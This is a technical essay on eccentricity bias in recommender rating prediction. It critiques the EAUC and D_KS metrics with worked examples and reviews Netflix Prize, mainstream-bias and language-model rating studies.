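Paz-Ruza and colleagues trace eccentricity bias to the way each entity's values are distributed. Most users rate most films near their own average, and most films get ratings near the film's average. A model that predicts values close to these averages is therefore nearly right about most pairs. It is badly wrong about a few, but those few have little weight in the average error that training minimises.

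If a user has given 80 films four stars, ten films three and ten films five, predicting four stars every time gives an MAE of 0.2 and an RMSE of 0.45, without any knowledge of which films the user prefers. For a user whose hundred ratings are spread evenly from one to five stars, the best constant prediction has an MAE of 1.2 and an RMSE of 1.41. Learning the second user's taste can therefore reduce a model's error far more than learning the first user's.

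This explains why a model can score well without learning much about unusual cases, but it doesn't fully explain the pull, because clustering and the pull can each occur without the other. In Ting's simulation, the true outcomes were spread evenly over their range, yet the predictions were still pulled toward the mean. In the noise-free data of Malhotra and Karanicolas, the outcomes clustered around the mean in a bell curve, and ordinary linear regression predicted them all perfectly. The best possible predictor shows the pull only when information is missing or noisy.

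Clustering does affect which outcomes the pull applies to. In the Gaussian example, small signals are more common than large ones, so an outcome of 2 more often comes from a smaller signal plus positive noise than from a larger signal plus negative noise. If signals were spread evenly over a wide range and the noise were small, an outcome in the middle of the range would be equally likely to come from a signal above it or below it. The best predictor would then pull predictions toward the average only near the two ends of the range.

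### Two meanings of "bias"

Researchers disagree about whether to call this pull a bias. Lee and Chen (2024) call it one in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*. Their main example is software that estimates a person's age from brain scans, which tends to guess too low for older people and too high for younger people. To correct this, they constrain the model so that its predictions are right on average both for people above the mean age and for people below it. Ting also calls the pull a bias to correct.

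Dobbels and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their galaxies, where the model underestimated the largest values and overestimated the smallest. They call this regression towards the mean, a term that goes back to Francis Galton's work in the 1880s. Whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Dobbels and colleagues argue that their predictions are unbiased and should not be corrected.

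The two sides select cases differently before they average the errors. Lee and Chen group cases by the outcome and ask whether the predictions for people who really are 80 average 80. Dobbels and colleagues group cases by the prediction and ask whether galaxies with a given predicted value have that value on average. In symbols, the two requirements are

$$E[\hat r \mid r] = r \quad \text{(given the outcome)} \qquad\qquad E[r \mid \hat r] = \hat r \quad \text{(given the prediction)}$$

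The best predictor in the Gaussian example meets the second requirement but not the first. Among cases where it predicts 0.6 above the average, the outcomes also average 0.6 above. But among cases where the outcome is 2 above, its predictions average only 0.6 above.

No imperfect model can meet both requirements. The first makes the average of $\hat r \times r$ equal the average of $r^2$, and the second makes it equal the average of $\hat r^2$. The mean squared error is the average of $\hat r^2 - 2\hat r r + r^2$, so it is zero when both requirements hold. MIT's *Some Further Notes on Bayesian Statistics* (2015) states a similar result for statistical estimators and calls the two properties virtually incompatible.

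Forcing a model to meet the first requirement can substantially increase its error. In the Gaussian example, it would mean dividing the signal by 0.3, so that an outcome of 2 gets an average prediction of 2. RMSE would rise from 0.84 to 1.53, which is worse than the 1.0 from predicting the average every time. The stretched predictions would still look better to anyone who checked only extreme outcomes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Lee and Chen report a smaller increase in one simulation with lasso, a penalised form of linear regression, where their constraint almost removed the pull but raised the test RMSE from 0.56 to 0.68. They accept this increase. They also prove that shrinking an unbiased prediction toward the mean can lower its squared error, which is why ordinary training tends to produce the pull.

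Which requirement matters more depends on the use. Someone choosing a film sees only the prediction, not the outcome, so it helps if films predicted to get four stars average four. A flood forecaster has more reason to worry about how accurate the estimates are when the rain is heavy. *Improving multisensor estimation of heavy-to-extreme precipitation via conditional bias-penalized optimal estimation* describes a way of merging radar and rain-gauge data that is designed to reduce the error given the true rainfall.

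## How does the eccentricity curve measure this pull?

Paz-Ruza and colleagues propose the Eccentricity-Area Under the Curve (EAUC), a metric that sorts test pairs by how unusual their observed values are, then measures how large the errors are along that ordering.

### From test pairs to a single score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Average the training values of every user and every item. Test values stay out of these averages, because an unusual test value would otherwise draw the dyadic mean value (DMV) toward itself and look less eccentric than it is.
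2. For each test pair, compute the eccentricity (the distance between the observed value and the DMV) and the absolute error of the prediction.
3. Sort the pairs from least to most eccentric, plot error against eccentricity, and join neighbouring points with straight lines.
4. Add up the area under the line. Each stretch between two neighbouring points is a trapezoid, whose area is the gap in eccentricity times the average of the two errors.
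5. Divide by the square of the range of values, which is 4² = 16 on a scale from 1 to 5.

If $x_k$ is the eccentricity of the $k$-th pair in the sorted list, $a_k$ its absolute error and $R$ the range, then

$$\text{EAUC} = \frac{1}{R^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(x_{k+1}-x_k)\,\frac{a_k+a_{k+1}}{2}$$

Take three test pairs on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Eccentricity | Model's error | Error from always predicting the DMV |
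|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 |

The model's first trapezoid has an area of 1 × (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 and its second an area of 1 × (0.8 + 1.6)/2 = 1.2. The total is 1.7, and dividing by 16 gives an EAUC of 0.106. Always predicting the DMV, which uses only two averages, gives an area of 2 and an EAUC of 0.125, so the model is only 15% better on this metric.

Dividing the area by the squared range keeps the score between 0 and 1, as long as predictions stay on the scale, because neither an error nor an eccentricity can then exceed the range. It also makes the score independent of the scale's units, since doubling every number on the scale would multiply both the area and the squared range by four.

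The DMV predictor's error always equals the eccentricity, so its line rises at 45 degrees. Its EAUC reaches 0.5 only if eccentricities run from zero to the whole range. On a five-star scale, that would take something like a one-star rating from a user who had otherwise given only fives, for a film that had otherwise received only fives. A model can therefore score below 0.5 and still be worse than the DMV predictor. On the three pairs above, a model with an EAUC of 0.2 would be far worse.

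The paper's algorithm uses the absolute error, but its formula uses the squared error. The absolute error is almost certainly the intended one, because the normalisation doesn't work with squared errors. Doubling every number on the scale would double the score, and the maximum on a five-star scale would be 4 instead of 1. The example would score 0.121 instead of 0.106.

### Rare pairs with a lot of weight

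Collecting the terms that belong to each pair shows how much its error counts:

$$\text{area} = \sum_k w_k\,a_k \qquad \text{where} \qquad w_k = \frac{x_{k+1}-x_{k-1}}{2}$$

The first and last pairs have one neighbour each, so their weight is half the gap to that neighbour. MAE gives every pair the same weight, whereas EAUC gives a pair more weight the further its neighbours are from each other. For the five test pairs in the film grid, the weights are:

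| Pair | Eccentricity | Weight | Absolute error | Contribution to area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Fargo | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Heat | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Joe, Alien | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Mia, Fargo | 1.50 | 1.250 | 1.0 | 1.250 |
| Mia, Titanic | 3.25 | 0.875 | 2.0 | 1.750 |

The area is 3.375 and the EAUC is 0.211. Mia's two ratings account for 89% of the area, compared with 75% of the MAE.

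In a large test set the weights differ much more. Suppose 990 of 1,000 test pairs have eccentricities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other ten have eccentricities spread evenly from just above 1 to 3. Two models make these errors:

| | Error on the 990 | Error on the ten | MAE | EAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.505 | 0.156 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.312 | 0.206 |

Model B is better on 99% of the pairs and has a much lower MAE, but model A has the lower EAUC. The ten eccentric pairs cover two thirds of the curve's width and account for 80% of the area under model A's curve.

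This is partly intentional, because the metric is meant to expose errors that ordinary pairs would hide. But the choice between A and B then depends on ten ratings, and another random test set would contain a different ten. A small difference in EAUC means little unless it persists on other splits of the data.

The most eccentric pair also determines how wide the curve is, so adding a perfect prediction can raise EAUC. Suppose the first example had a fourth pair, with an eccentricity of 3, and the model predicted it perfectly. MAE would fall from 0.87 to 0.65, as it should. EAUC would rise from 0.106 to 0.156, because the line would continue from an error of 1.6 at eccentricity 2 down to zero at eccentricity 3, adding a triangle with an area of 0.8. EAUC scores can therefore be compared between models tested on the same pairs, since the weights are the same for every model, but not between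 different test sets, even if both sets come from the same data.

### A flat curve and a rising curve can have the same area

EAUC measures the area under the curve, not its slope. Cora, Dev, Eli and Fay, the four users from the first section, show why this matters. Each rated four films 2, 3, 3 and 4 stars. If every user and every film averages 3 stars in the training data, all the DMVs are 3, so the two ordinary films have an eccentricity of 0 and the other two have an eccentricity of 1.

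| User | Error at eccentricity 0 | Error at eccentricity 1 | Area | EAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Eli | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Fay | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

Only Fay's predictions are pulled toward the average. Dev's errors shrink as eccentricity grows, and Eli's predictions are all half a star too low. Fay's curve rises, Dev's falls and Eli's stays flat, but the area under each is the same. A model can therefore have a high EAUC because it is poor everywhere, without being especially weak on unusual pairs.

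Comparing EAUC with MAE helps in most real datasets, where ordinary pairs far outnumber eccentric ones. Dividing the area by the width of the curve gives its average height in stars. If error doesn't depend on eccentricity, this height is close to the MAE. For model B above, the height is 1.10 stars and the MAE is 0.31, so the errors must be concentrated on the eccentric pairs. The comparison doesn't separate Dev from Fay, who have as many eccentric pairs as ordinary ones, but a plot of the curve would.

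The curve also doesn't show the direction of errors. If a rating is one star above the DMV, a prediction 0.2 above the DMV misses by 0.8 stars, and so does a prediction 1.8 above it. The first is pulled toward the average, while the second exaggerates how unusual the pair is. Paz-Ruza and colleagues applied simple corrections to the predictions of finished models to show that EAUC responds intuitively. A correction that stretched predictions too far from the average would replace the first kind of error with the second, and the curve of absolute errors could look the same. Counting errors toward the DMV as positive and errors away from it as negative would distinguish the two.

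EAUC doesn't identify the person or item with the bad predictions either. It pools all test pairs, so the film grid would still score 0.211 if Mia's two ratings came from two different users who each had her average. An evaluator could draw a curve for each user, but Mia's would have only two points. Separate curves work better for users or items with many test pairs, such as a popular film.

### Scores from different datasets

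Many film services use a scale from half a star to five stars, which has a range of 4.5, while a scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4. The same errors and eccentricities, with an area of 1.7, give an EAUC of 0.084 on the first scale and 0.106 on the second.

The problem is worse when values have no fixed scale and the range has to come from the data. Suppose all values in a dataset lie between 0 and 10 except for one training value of 100. The outlier raises the squared range from 100 to 10,000, so the EAUC would fall to a hundredth of its former value even if every prediction stayed the same.

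Dividing a model's EAUC by the DMV predictor's EAUC on the same test pairs cancels the range. In the film grid, the DMV predictor scores 0.328, so the ratio is 0.211/0.328, or 0.64. If a model always covered a fraction $w$ of the distance from the DMV to the observed value, the ratio would be $1-w$. A model with a ratio near 1 is hardly better on this metric than averaging the two means.

A ratio of zero is rarely a realistic target, though. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, 70% of the variance was noise, so even the best possible predictor would have a ratio of about 0.73 over outcomes up to 3 above or below the average. A model can therefore have a high ratio even when nobody could improve it without better inputs.

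Paz-Ruza and colleagues also compare models with random guessing. They report "worse-than-random predictive power" in eccentric cases, but this doesn't show that guessing would be a better policy, because nobody knows in advance which cases will be eccentric. If "random" means a guess spread evenly between 1 and 5, the guess misses a true rating of 1 by 2 stars on average, so any model that predicts more than 3 stars there does worse. For a pair with a DMV of 4, predicting the DMV misses a one-star rating by 3 stars. But if the rating turns out to be 4, the DMV is exactly right and the random guess misses by 1.25 stars on average.

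### D_KS, a score for the dataset

EAUC requires a trained model, but Paz-Ruza and colleagues pair it with a score called D_KS that describes the data alone. They attribute eccentricity bias to unevenly distributed values, so D_KS measures that unevenness and is meant to predict how prone a dataset is to the bias.

The score uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This distance is the largest difference, across all possible values, between the share of observations at or below a value in one distribution and the share in the other. D_KS is the average distance between each entity's values and a uniform distribution, in which all values are equally common.

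Here is the calculation for the previous section's user with 80 fours, ten threes and ten fives:

| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| This user | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap | 20 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

The largest gap is 50 percentage points, so the distance is 0.5. A user whose ratings were spread evenly from one to five would have a distance of 0.

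D_KS measures how uneven a user's ratings are, which is different from how closely they cluster around an average. A user who gives every film three stars has a distance of 0.4, and one who gives every film five stars has a distance of 0.8, although both are equally easy to predict. A user who gives half of all films one star and the other half five has a distance of only 0.3, and so appears the least risky of the three. Yet every one of that user's ratings is two stars from their own average, which is what a model with no other information would predict.

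Short histories also inflate the score. Suppose each user had rated only one film, and the ratings were spread evenly over the five values. A single rating of 1 or 5 has a distance of 0.8, a 2 or 4 has 0.6, and a 3 has 0.4. The average over users is 0.64, which is higher than for the user with 80 fours, even though nothing in the data suggests that anyone's taste is uneven. A dataset may therefore look risky under D_KS partly because most of its entities have few values. Sparse data do make predictions harder, so the warning may still be right, but for a reason the score isn't meant to capture.

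D_KS also contains no information about noise or missing inputs, which can cause the pull even when outcomes are spread evenly, as in Ting's simulation.

### Half of each offset

EAUC depends on the DMV being a sensible estimate of what is normal for a pair. Let $\mu$ be the overall mean, and let $b_u$ and $b_i$ be the amounts by which the user's and the item's averages differ from it. Then

$$\text{DMV}_{ui} = \frac{(\mu + b_u) + (\mu + b_i)}{2} = \mu + \frac{b_u + b_i}{2}$$

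A mean-effects predictor that uses the same offsets gives $\mu + b_u + b_i$. The DMV includes only half of each offset.

That is why a rating that a mean-effects predictor gets exactly right can still count as eccentric. A rating can also have zero eccentricity when the predictor gets it wrong. If the overall mean is 3.6 and the user and the film both average 2.6, the DMV is 2.6, but the predictor adds both offsets to the overall mean and gives 1.6. A rating of 2.6 is then a full star above the prediction, yet its eccentricity is 0.

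The two estimates differ most when both offsets are large and have the same sign, as when a harsh critic rates a bad film or an enthusiast rates a classic. When a generous user rates an unpopular film, the offsets can cancel, leaving both estimates close to the overall mean.

This affects the horizontal axis of the curve, not the size of the errors. A model that correctly predicts 1.6 is credited with an accurate prediction at an eccentricity of 1, but it can make that prediction by adding two offsets, without learning anything about whether this film suits this user. A lower EAUC than the DMV predictor's is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned individual tastes, and a mean-effects predictor is a more demanding baseline.

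Older figures give a rough idea of how much the halving matters for film ratings. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* used the same half-sum as a fallback when its main method couldn't make a prediction. On a sample of 25,000 Netflix users, the half-sum had an RMSE of 0.9651, compared with 1.0070 for the user's average alone and 1.0103 for the film's average alone. Because the half-sum's error for each pair is that pair's eccentricity, 0.9651 is also the root mean square eccentricity of those test ratings.

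Now assume that the offsets simply add up, are unrelated to each other and are known precisely. Write $A$ and $B$ for the variances of the user and film offsets and $\sigma^2$ for the variance that remains after both. The user's average misses the film's offset, the film's average misses the user's, and the half-sum misses half of each:

$$\sigma^2 + B = 1.0070^2 \qquad \sigma^2 + A = 1.0103^2 \qquad \sigma^2 + \frac{A+B}{4} = 0.9651^2$$

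Solving these gives $\sigma^2 \approx 0.845$, so a prediction that adds both offsets in full would have an RMSE of about 0.92. The mean squared eccentricity is 0.931, and halving the offsets accounts for the difference of 0.086, about 9% of the total. On these assumptions, most of the eccentricity in the Netflix sample is real deviation from what the two averages suggest. The distortion from halving is modest overall, but it falls mainly on pairs whose offsets reinforce each other.

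An evaluator could replace the DMV with a centre that uses both offsets and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. *Slope One Predictors for Online Rating-Based Collaborative Filtering* describes a suitable baseline, Bias from Mean, which takes the user's average and adds the average amount by which people rated the item above or below their own averages. In the film grid, Joe and Ben each rated *Titanic* one star above their own average, so the estimate for Mia, whose average is 4, is 5.

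| Pair | Observed | DMV | Distance from DMV | Bias from Mean | Distance from Bias from Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Fargo | 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben, Heat | 3 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Joe, Alien | 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Mia, Fargo | 5 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Mia, Titanic | 1 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

Mia's ratings are still the most unusual, but the other three change order. Joe's three stars for *Alien* look less surprising because the film's high average came from Ana and Mia, who both rate generously. Ana's rating of *Fargo* goes from the least eccentric of the five to the third most eccentric.

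Full offsets are less reliable when histories are short. The estimate of 5 for Mia and *Titanic* depends on one rating by Mia and two ratings of the film, which is weak evidence for a perfect score. Halving the offsets makes the DMV less extreme, much as a penalty does in matrix factorisation, but it shrinks them by the same proportion for a user with 500 ratings as for a user with one.

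## What does average error hide in film recommendation?

Paz-Ruza and colleagues demonstrated eccentricity bias on the Netflix ratings, using a matrix factorisation model with an RMSE of 0.822. This is lower than the Netflix Prize winner's 0.8567, most likely because their test ratings were easier to predict rather than because their model was better.

### A good score at every star level

They first grouped the test ratings by number of stars and compared the model with random guessing. The model had lower error at every level. On one-star ratings, its RMSE was 1.681, against 2.309 for guessing.

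The figure of 2.309 is what we get from guesses spread evenly between 1 and 5. Such guesses average 3 and have a variance of 4/3, so their mean squared error on a rating of $r$ is $4/3 + (r-3)^2$:

| Observed rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE of random guessing | 2.309 | 1.528 | 1.155 | 1.528 | 2.309 |

Checking the error at each star level isn't enough to show how well the model predicts unusual ratings. The model does better than chance on one-star ratings, which are fairly rare, but not all of them are unusual. A harsh critic may well give one star to a film that everybody dislikes, while an enthusiast would rarely give one star to a classic.

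Paz-Ruza and colleagues separated these cases by comparing ratings with a dyadic mean value (DMV) between 2.0 and 2.5 to those with a DMV between 4.0 and 4.5. In the low range, a one-star rating is at most 1.5 stars from the DMV, while a five-star rating is at least 2.5 stars away. In the high range, a five-star rating is at most 1 star away, while a one-star rating is at least 3 stars away. The model did worse than random guessing on highly eccentric ratings, such as five stars in the low range or one star in the high range.

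A rough calculation shows why. Take an overall mean of 3.6 stars and a pair in the middle of each slice, with a DMV of 2.25 or 4.25. A mean-effects predictor, which adds the user and film offsets in full, gives 0.9 for the first pair, which we can round up to the bottom of the scale, and 4.9 for the second. The Netflix contest figures suggested that a good model covers about a quarter of the distance from the mean-effects estimate to the observed rating. Its typical predictions would then be:

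| | DMV 2.25 | DMV 4.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-effects estimate | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Prediction when the user gave 1 star | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Prediction when the user gave 5 stars | 2.0 | 4.9 |

In each slice, the model predicts the expected rating almost exactly but misses the unexpected one by about 3 stars. A random guess has an RMSE of 2.3 on both.

A single RMSE for all the one-star ratings hides differences in error among them. If three quarters of them had an error of 1.0 and one quarter had an error of 2.9, their RMSE would be 1.69, close to the 1.681 that Paz-Ruza and colleagues found. Even with a global RMSE of 0.822, as many as one rating in eight could have an error of 2.309 or more.

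The slices consist of user-film pairs, so they don't identify any person the model serves badly. The comparison also selects ratings by their outcome, and even the best possible predictor can fail a test built that way. Still, the demonstration shows that a model can look sound overall and at every star level while being badly wrong about a definable set of ratings.

### One film among 17,770

*Napoleon Dynamite* is an independent comedy from 2004 that became a cult hit and was very popular on Netflix. Len Bertoni, a leading contestant for the Netflix Prize, attributed 15 percent of his remaining error to this one film. *Netflix Prize* (Slee, 2009) quotes a New York Times article in which Bertoni says he could usually predict ratings of ordinary hits such as *Lethal Weapon* to within 0.8 stars. For films like *Napoleon Dynamite*, he was off by an average of 1.2 stars.

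The 15 percent is a share of the improvement he still needed to win the prize, not of his total error. Clive Thompson, who wrote the article, explained in WNYC Studios' *Knowing Me, Knowing You* that a contestant who could predict *Napoleon Dynamite* accurately would be 15 percent of the rest of the way to the million dollars. The film was one of 17,770 and could not account for 15 percent of all his error, because its 116,362 ratings were only about 0.12% of those Netflix released. Even with the large error that remained in the winning entry, it would contribute only about 0.2% of the total squared error.

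That reading holds up. Thompson put the leading contestants at an improvement of about 9.5% over Cinematch, which corresponds to an RMSE of 0.862. To reach the target of 0.8572, they had to lower the mean squared error by about 0.0083. If *Napoleon Dynamite* made up the same share of the test ratings as of the released ones, perfect predictions for it would have lowered the mean squared error by

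$$\frac{116{,}362}{100{,}480{,}507} \times 1.1934^2 \approx 0.0016$$

where 1.1934 is the film's RMSE in the winning entry. That is about a fifth of the remaining distance. The film mattered to contestants because they were competing over tiny differences. To a company that only wanted a low RMSE, it would have been close to invisible.

After the contest, Slee downloaded the winning entry's predictions and plotted each film's error against its number of ratings. *Napoleon Dynamite*, with an RMSE of 1.1934, had a higher error than any other film with more than 50,000 ratings. Some films with only a handful of ratings were harder to predict, but contestants had little reason to work on them or even notice them.

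Slee considers the winning entry just as bad on this film as Bertoni's. This may be slightly unfair to the winners, because if Bertoni's 1.2 stars was a mean absolute error, his RMSE would have been higher. Even so, the improvement was probably modest.

Thompson said that viewers either loved or hated such films, so the ratings were "all five stars and one stars". That must be an exaggeration, at least if the winning model predicted these ratings as badly as he suggests. With half the ratings at one star and half at five, predicting 3 every time would give an RMSE of 2, far above 1.19. Either many viewers gave the film two, three or four stars, or the model could predict, for many viewers, whether they would love or hate it.

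Checking the film's signed bias would probably not have revealed the problem. With over 100,000 ratings, a model can learn the film's average very precisely, so overestimates and underestimates should nearly cancel. The errors still affect individual viewers, some of whom are recommended a film they hate while others never hear of one they would love.

Bertoni's 25 hardest titles also included *Lost in Translation*, *Sideways*, *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *I Heart Huckabees*, which the article describes as culturally or politically polarizing. Opinions of such films still follow patterns. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) fits the Netflix data with a statistical model in which liking one film can be correlated with liking another. Its most strongly correlated pairs include *Napoleon Dynamite* with each of *Lost in Translation*, *Sideways* and *The Royal Tenenbaums*. Matrix factorisation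 can also use this kind of pattern, yet the winning blend's error on *Napoleon Dynamite* was still almost 40% above the global RMSE.

It is unclear how much of that error anyone could have removed. Feuerverger and colleagues thought the ten percent improvement was close to the best attainable on this data, partly because people rate inconsistently. Jasberg and Sizov later estimated the limit at an RMSE of 0.669, which leaves considerably more room for improvement.

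Contestants did much better with another kind of quirk. People's rating standards drift over time and depend on what they have just watched, and Gavin Potter, a contestant with a background in psychology, tried to exploit this. The winners built such effects into their baseline predictors, which let film and user offsets change over time and accounted for how many films the user had rated that day. According to Slee, a model with only these effects was significantly more accurate than the original Cinematch, although it contained nothing about which films suited which user. Slee counts this as solving the problem of quirky users. It solves the problem for people like Eli, whose ratings the model consistently underestimated, but not for people with unusual preferences.

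### Who counts as a viewer with unusual taste?

Researchers describe such people as non-mainstream users, but they disagree about how to identify them. Li (2023), in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, compares four measures proposed by Zhu and Caverlee:

| Measure | A user is mainstream if |
|---|---|
| Similarity | the items they chose overlap, on average, with those other users chose |
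| Density | they have enough close neighbours among the other users |
| Distribution | their choices resemble those of the average user, which means popular items |
| Deep outlier detection | a neural network trained to spot outliers finds them ordinary |

On MovieLens 1M, a film dataset with about 6,000 users, the four measures are somewhat correlated, but their results differ greatly. The similarity and distribution measures place most users in the middle and few at the extremes. The other two are heavily skewed, in opposite directions. The same user can therefore be mainstream by one measure and an outlier by another.

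The similarity measure is based on which films people chose, not how they rated them. Someone who watches only blockbusters would therefore count as mainstream, even if they hate the ones everybody loves and their ratings are highly eccentric. A viewer of obscure films would be far from the mainstream, but their ratings would have low eccentricity if they agreed with those of the films' other viewers. A study of non-mainstream users may therefore cover different people from those affected by eccentricity bias.

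Li suggests avoiding these definitions and using the accuracy of a user's recommendations as a stand-in for how mainstream the user's taste is. This measure directly identifies users who get bad recommendations, and Li uses it to give them more weight in training. But it can't provide evidence that unusual taste causes bad recommendations, because it counts anyone who gets bad recommendations as unusual.

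Those experiments also measure accuracy with nDCG rather than rating error. nDCG is a ranking metric that rewards a system for placing relevant items near the top of a list. In the experiments, an item counts as relevant if the person rated it at all, so a film that somebody gave one star counts as a success if it appears at the top. A system could score well on nDCG and still predict five stars for that film.

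### Helping most users at the expense of the worst served

*Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) gives the most detailed figures on rating error itself. The researchers used reviews and ratings of Amazon instant videos, Amazon digital music and beers on BeerAdvocate, with between 3,700 and 5,600 users in each dataset. They started with DeepCoNN, a neural network that predicts a person's rating of an item from the reviews the person has written and the reviews the item has received. They then added autoencoders, which compress a text into a short list of numbers and try to reconstruct it. The model had to predict ratings from these numbers while keeping enough information to rebuild the reviews, which the researchers hoped would preserve what was distinctive about each person.

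They computed an RMSE for every user and sorted the users into four groups by how accurately DeepCoNN predicted their ratings. The table shows how much the autoencoders changed the average user's RMSE, measured in stars, in each group. Positive numbers mean lower error.

| | Best-served 10% | Next 40% | Next 40% | Worst-served 10% | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant video | −0.004 | +0.026 | +0.027 | −0.031 | +0.018 |
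| Digital music | +0.004 | +0.018 | +0.011 | −0.017 | +0.010 |
| BeerAdvocate | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

The middle 80% of users gained on all three datasets, and the worst-served tenth lost on all three. The changes for the best-served tenth could be due to chance. Li and colleagues regard the middle 80% as the non-mainstream users they wanted to help, and the losses among the worst-served as unintended harm to people whom such models can hardly satisfy anyway. Those losses arguably conflict with a literal reading of the paper's title.

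The global RMSE reflects little of this. It stayed within 0.004 stars of DeepCoNN's on every dataset as long as the autoencoders had a moderate weight in training. The researchers chose the weight that gave the largest average gain per user on validation data, and in 19 of 30 random splits of the data this choice made the global RMSE worse. Selecting by global RMSE would have ruled out those versions, even though the average user was better off with them.

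The groups are unreliable for the instant video dataset, however, because it has only about seven ratings per user and the test set contains a tenth of all ratings. Most users with any test ratings would have just one, so their "user RMSE" is the size of the error on that rating. Someone with ordinary taste falls into the worst-served tenth if that rating is for a film they unexpectedly loved. The BeerAdvocate figures are more trustworthy because users there have about 106 ratings each, with around eleven in the test set.

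Sorting people by their error under one model can also distort a comparison with a second. Users with almost no error under the first model can hardly improve under the second, and those with enormous errors have little room to get worse. Li and colleagues handle this well in a separate comparison between DeepCoNN and ordinary matrix factorisation, by also retraining the matrix factorisation model to check how much the errors shift by chance. The same effect should have made the worst-served tenth look slightly better with the autoencoders, but their results got worse, so it doesn't explain their loss.

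Replacing matrix factorisation with DeepCoNN lowered the global RMSE from 1.16 to 0.97 on instant video and from 1.04 to 0.67 on BeerAdvocate, and the people whom matrix factorisation had served worst gained the most. This is probably because DeepCoNN uses reviews, which contain information about a person's taste that a few star ratings don't.

### Listeners modelled with similar listeners

If a model serves unusual people badly because everybody else dominates its training, it might help to train a separate model for them. Bauer and Schedl (2019), in *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures*, did this with music, using data from 53,259 Last.fm users. They defined six measures of how closely a person's listening follows the mainstream. These differ in whether the mainstream is global or national, whether an artist's popularity means total plays or number of listeners, and whether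 they compare whole distributions of popularity or only the ranking of artists. For each measure, the researchers split the listeners of thirteen countries into thirds and trained a matrix factorisation model on each third separately.

They expected the least mainstream listeners to have the highest error. With the national measure based on rankings of plays, those listeners had the lowest:

| Measure | Least mainstream third | Middle third | Most mainstream third |
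|---|---|---|---|
| National, rankings, total plays | 20.4 | 26.9 | 28.7 |
| Global, distributions, number of listeners | 25.7 | 27.3 | 25.1 |

These RMSE values are in scaled play counts, not star ratings. The result depends on how popularity is defined. When Bauer and Schedl measured it by the number of listeners, the most mainstream third did slightly better than the least mainstream third (second row).

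A single model trained on everybody had an RMSE of 218.1, around eight times as high as any of these. The error fell just as much for the most mainstream third, from whom the single model should have learned the most, so something other than unusual taste must account for much of the difference. The figures therefore don't quite support the conclusion that unusual listeners do fine once they are grouped with similar listeners. The 218.1 is also an average over all listeners, so we can't tell from it whether unusual listeners were the worst off before the split.

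The comparison between thirds can also mislead. Play counts vary far more than star ratings, and if one group's counts vary less than another's, its RMSE will be lower even with an equally crude model. Dividing each group's RMSE by the error from predicting that group's average would make the comparison fairer. The study still casts doubt on the idea that people with specialised taste are unpredictable by nature, because a model trained only on such people had an RMSE at least as low as those of the models for everybody else.

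### Language models as rating predictors

The studies of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a language model that predicts ratings without special training can, like older models, have a low average error even if it doesn't capture what a particular person likes. There is much less evidence on how these models' errors are spread over users. They might be expected to treat people with unusual tastes differently than older models do, because they haven't learned from a grid of ratings in which popular tastes dominate.

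*A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4, 24 earlier ratings from each of 200 MovieLens users and asked them to predict 16 others. It computed an MAE for each user and averaged them. It also measured the share of film pairs that the predictions put in the right order, counting only pairs the user had rated differently. Tied predictions count as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

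| Method on MovieLens | Average user's MAE | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| User's own median rating | 0.817 | 0.500 |
| Ridge regression on genres | 0.845 | 0.558 |
| Phi-4 | 0.921 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.937 | 0.520 |

The best method by MAE predicts the same rating for every film a person might watch, as the model did for Fay, which is useless for choosing a film. Ridge regression, a simple penalised linear model, had a slightly higher MAE but a lower RMSE (1.042 against 1.127), and it could rank films to some extent. Averaging error over users keeps heavy raters from dominating the metric, but it doesn't make the metric sensitive to which films each person prefers.

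The audit then shuffled each person's past ratings among the films they had rated. This preserved how generously they rated but destroyed the information about what they liked. On MovieLens, the language models' errors rose by only 0.02 and 0.03 stars, too little to rule out chance. On Coat, a dataset of coat ratings, the same shuffling raised the errors by 0.14 and 0.21, so the models can use information about people's tastes when it is available. The film test was hard because the models were given only genres and anonymous numbers in place of titles. A larger model given the films' titles might do considerably better.

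*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) found that simple averages also do well in online shopping, where the average of a user's past ratings or of an item's ratings matched existing language-model methods on MAE and RMSE in four domains. The paper proposes a different test, in which a model ranks several users by how much each one likes the same item relative to their own average rating. Results on this test correlated only weakly with MAE and RMSE.

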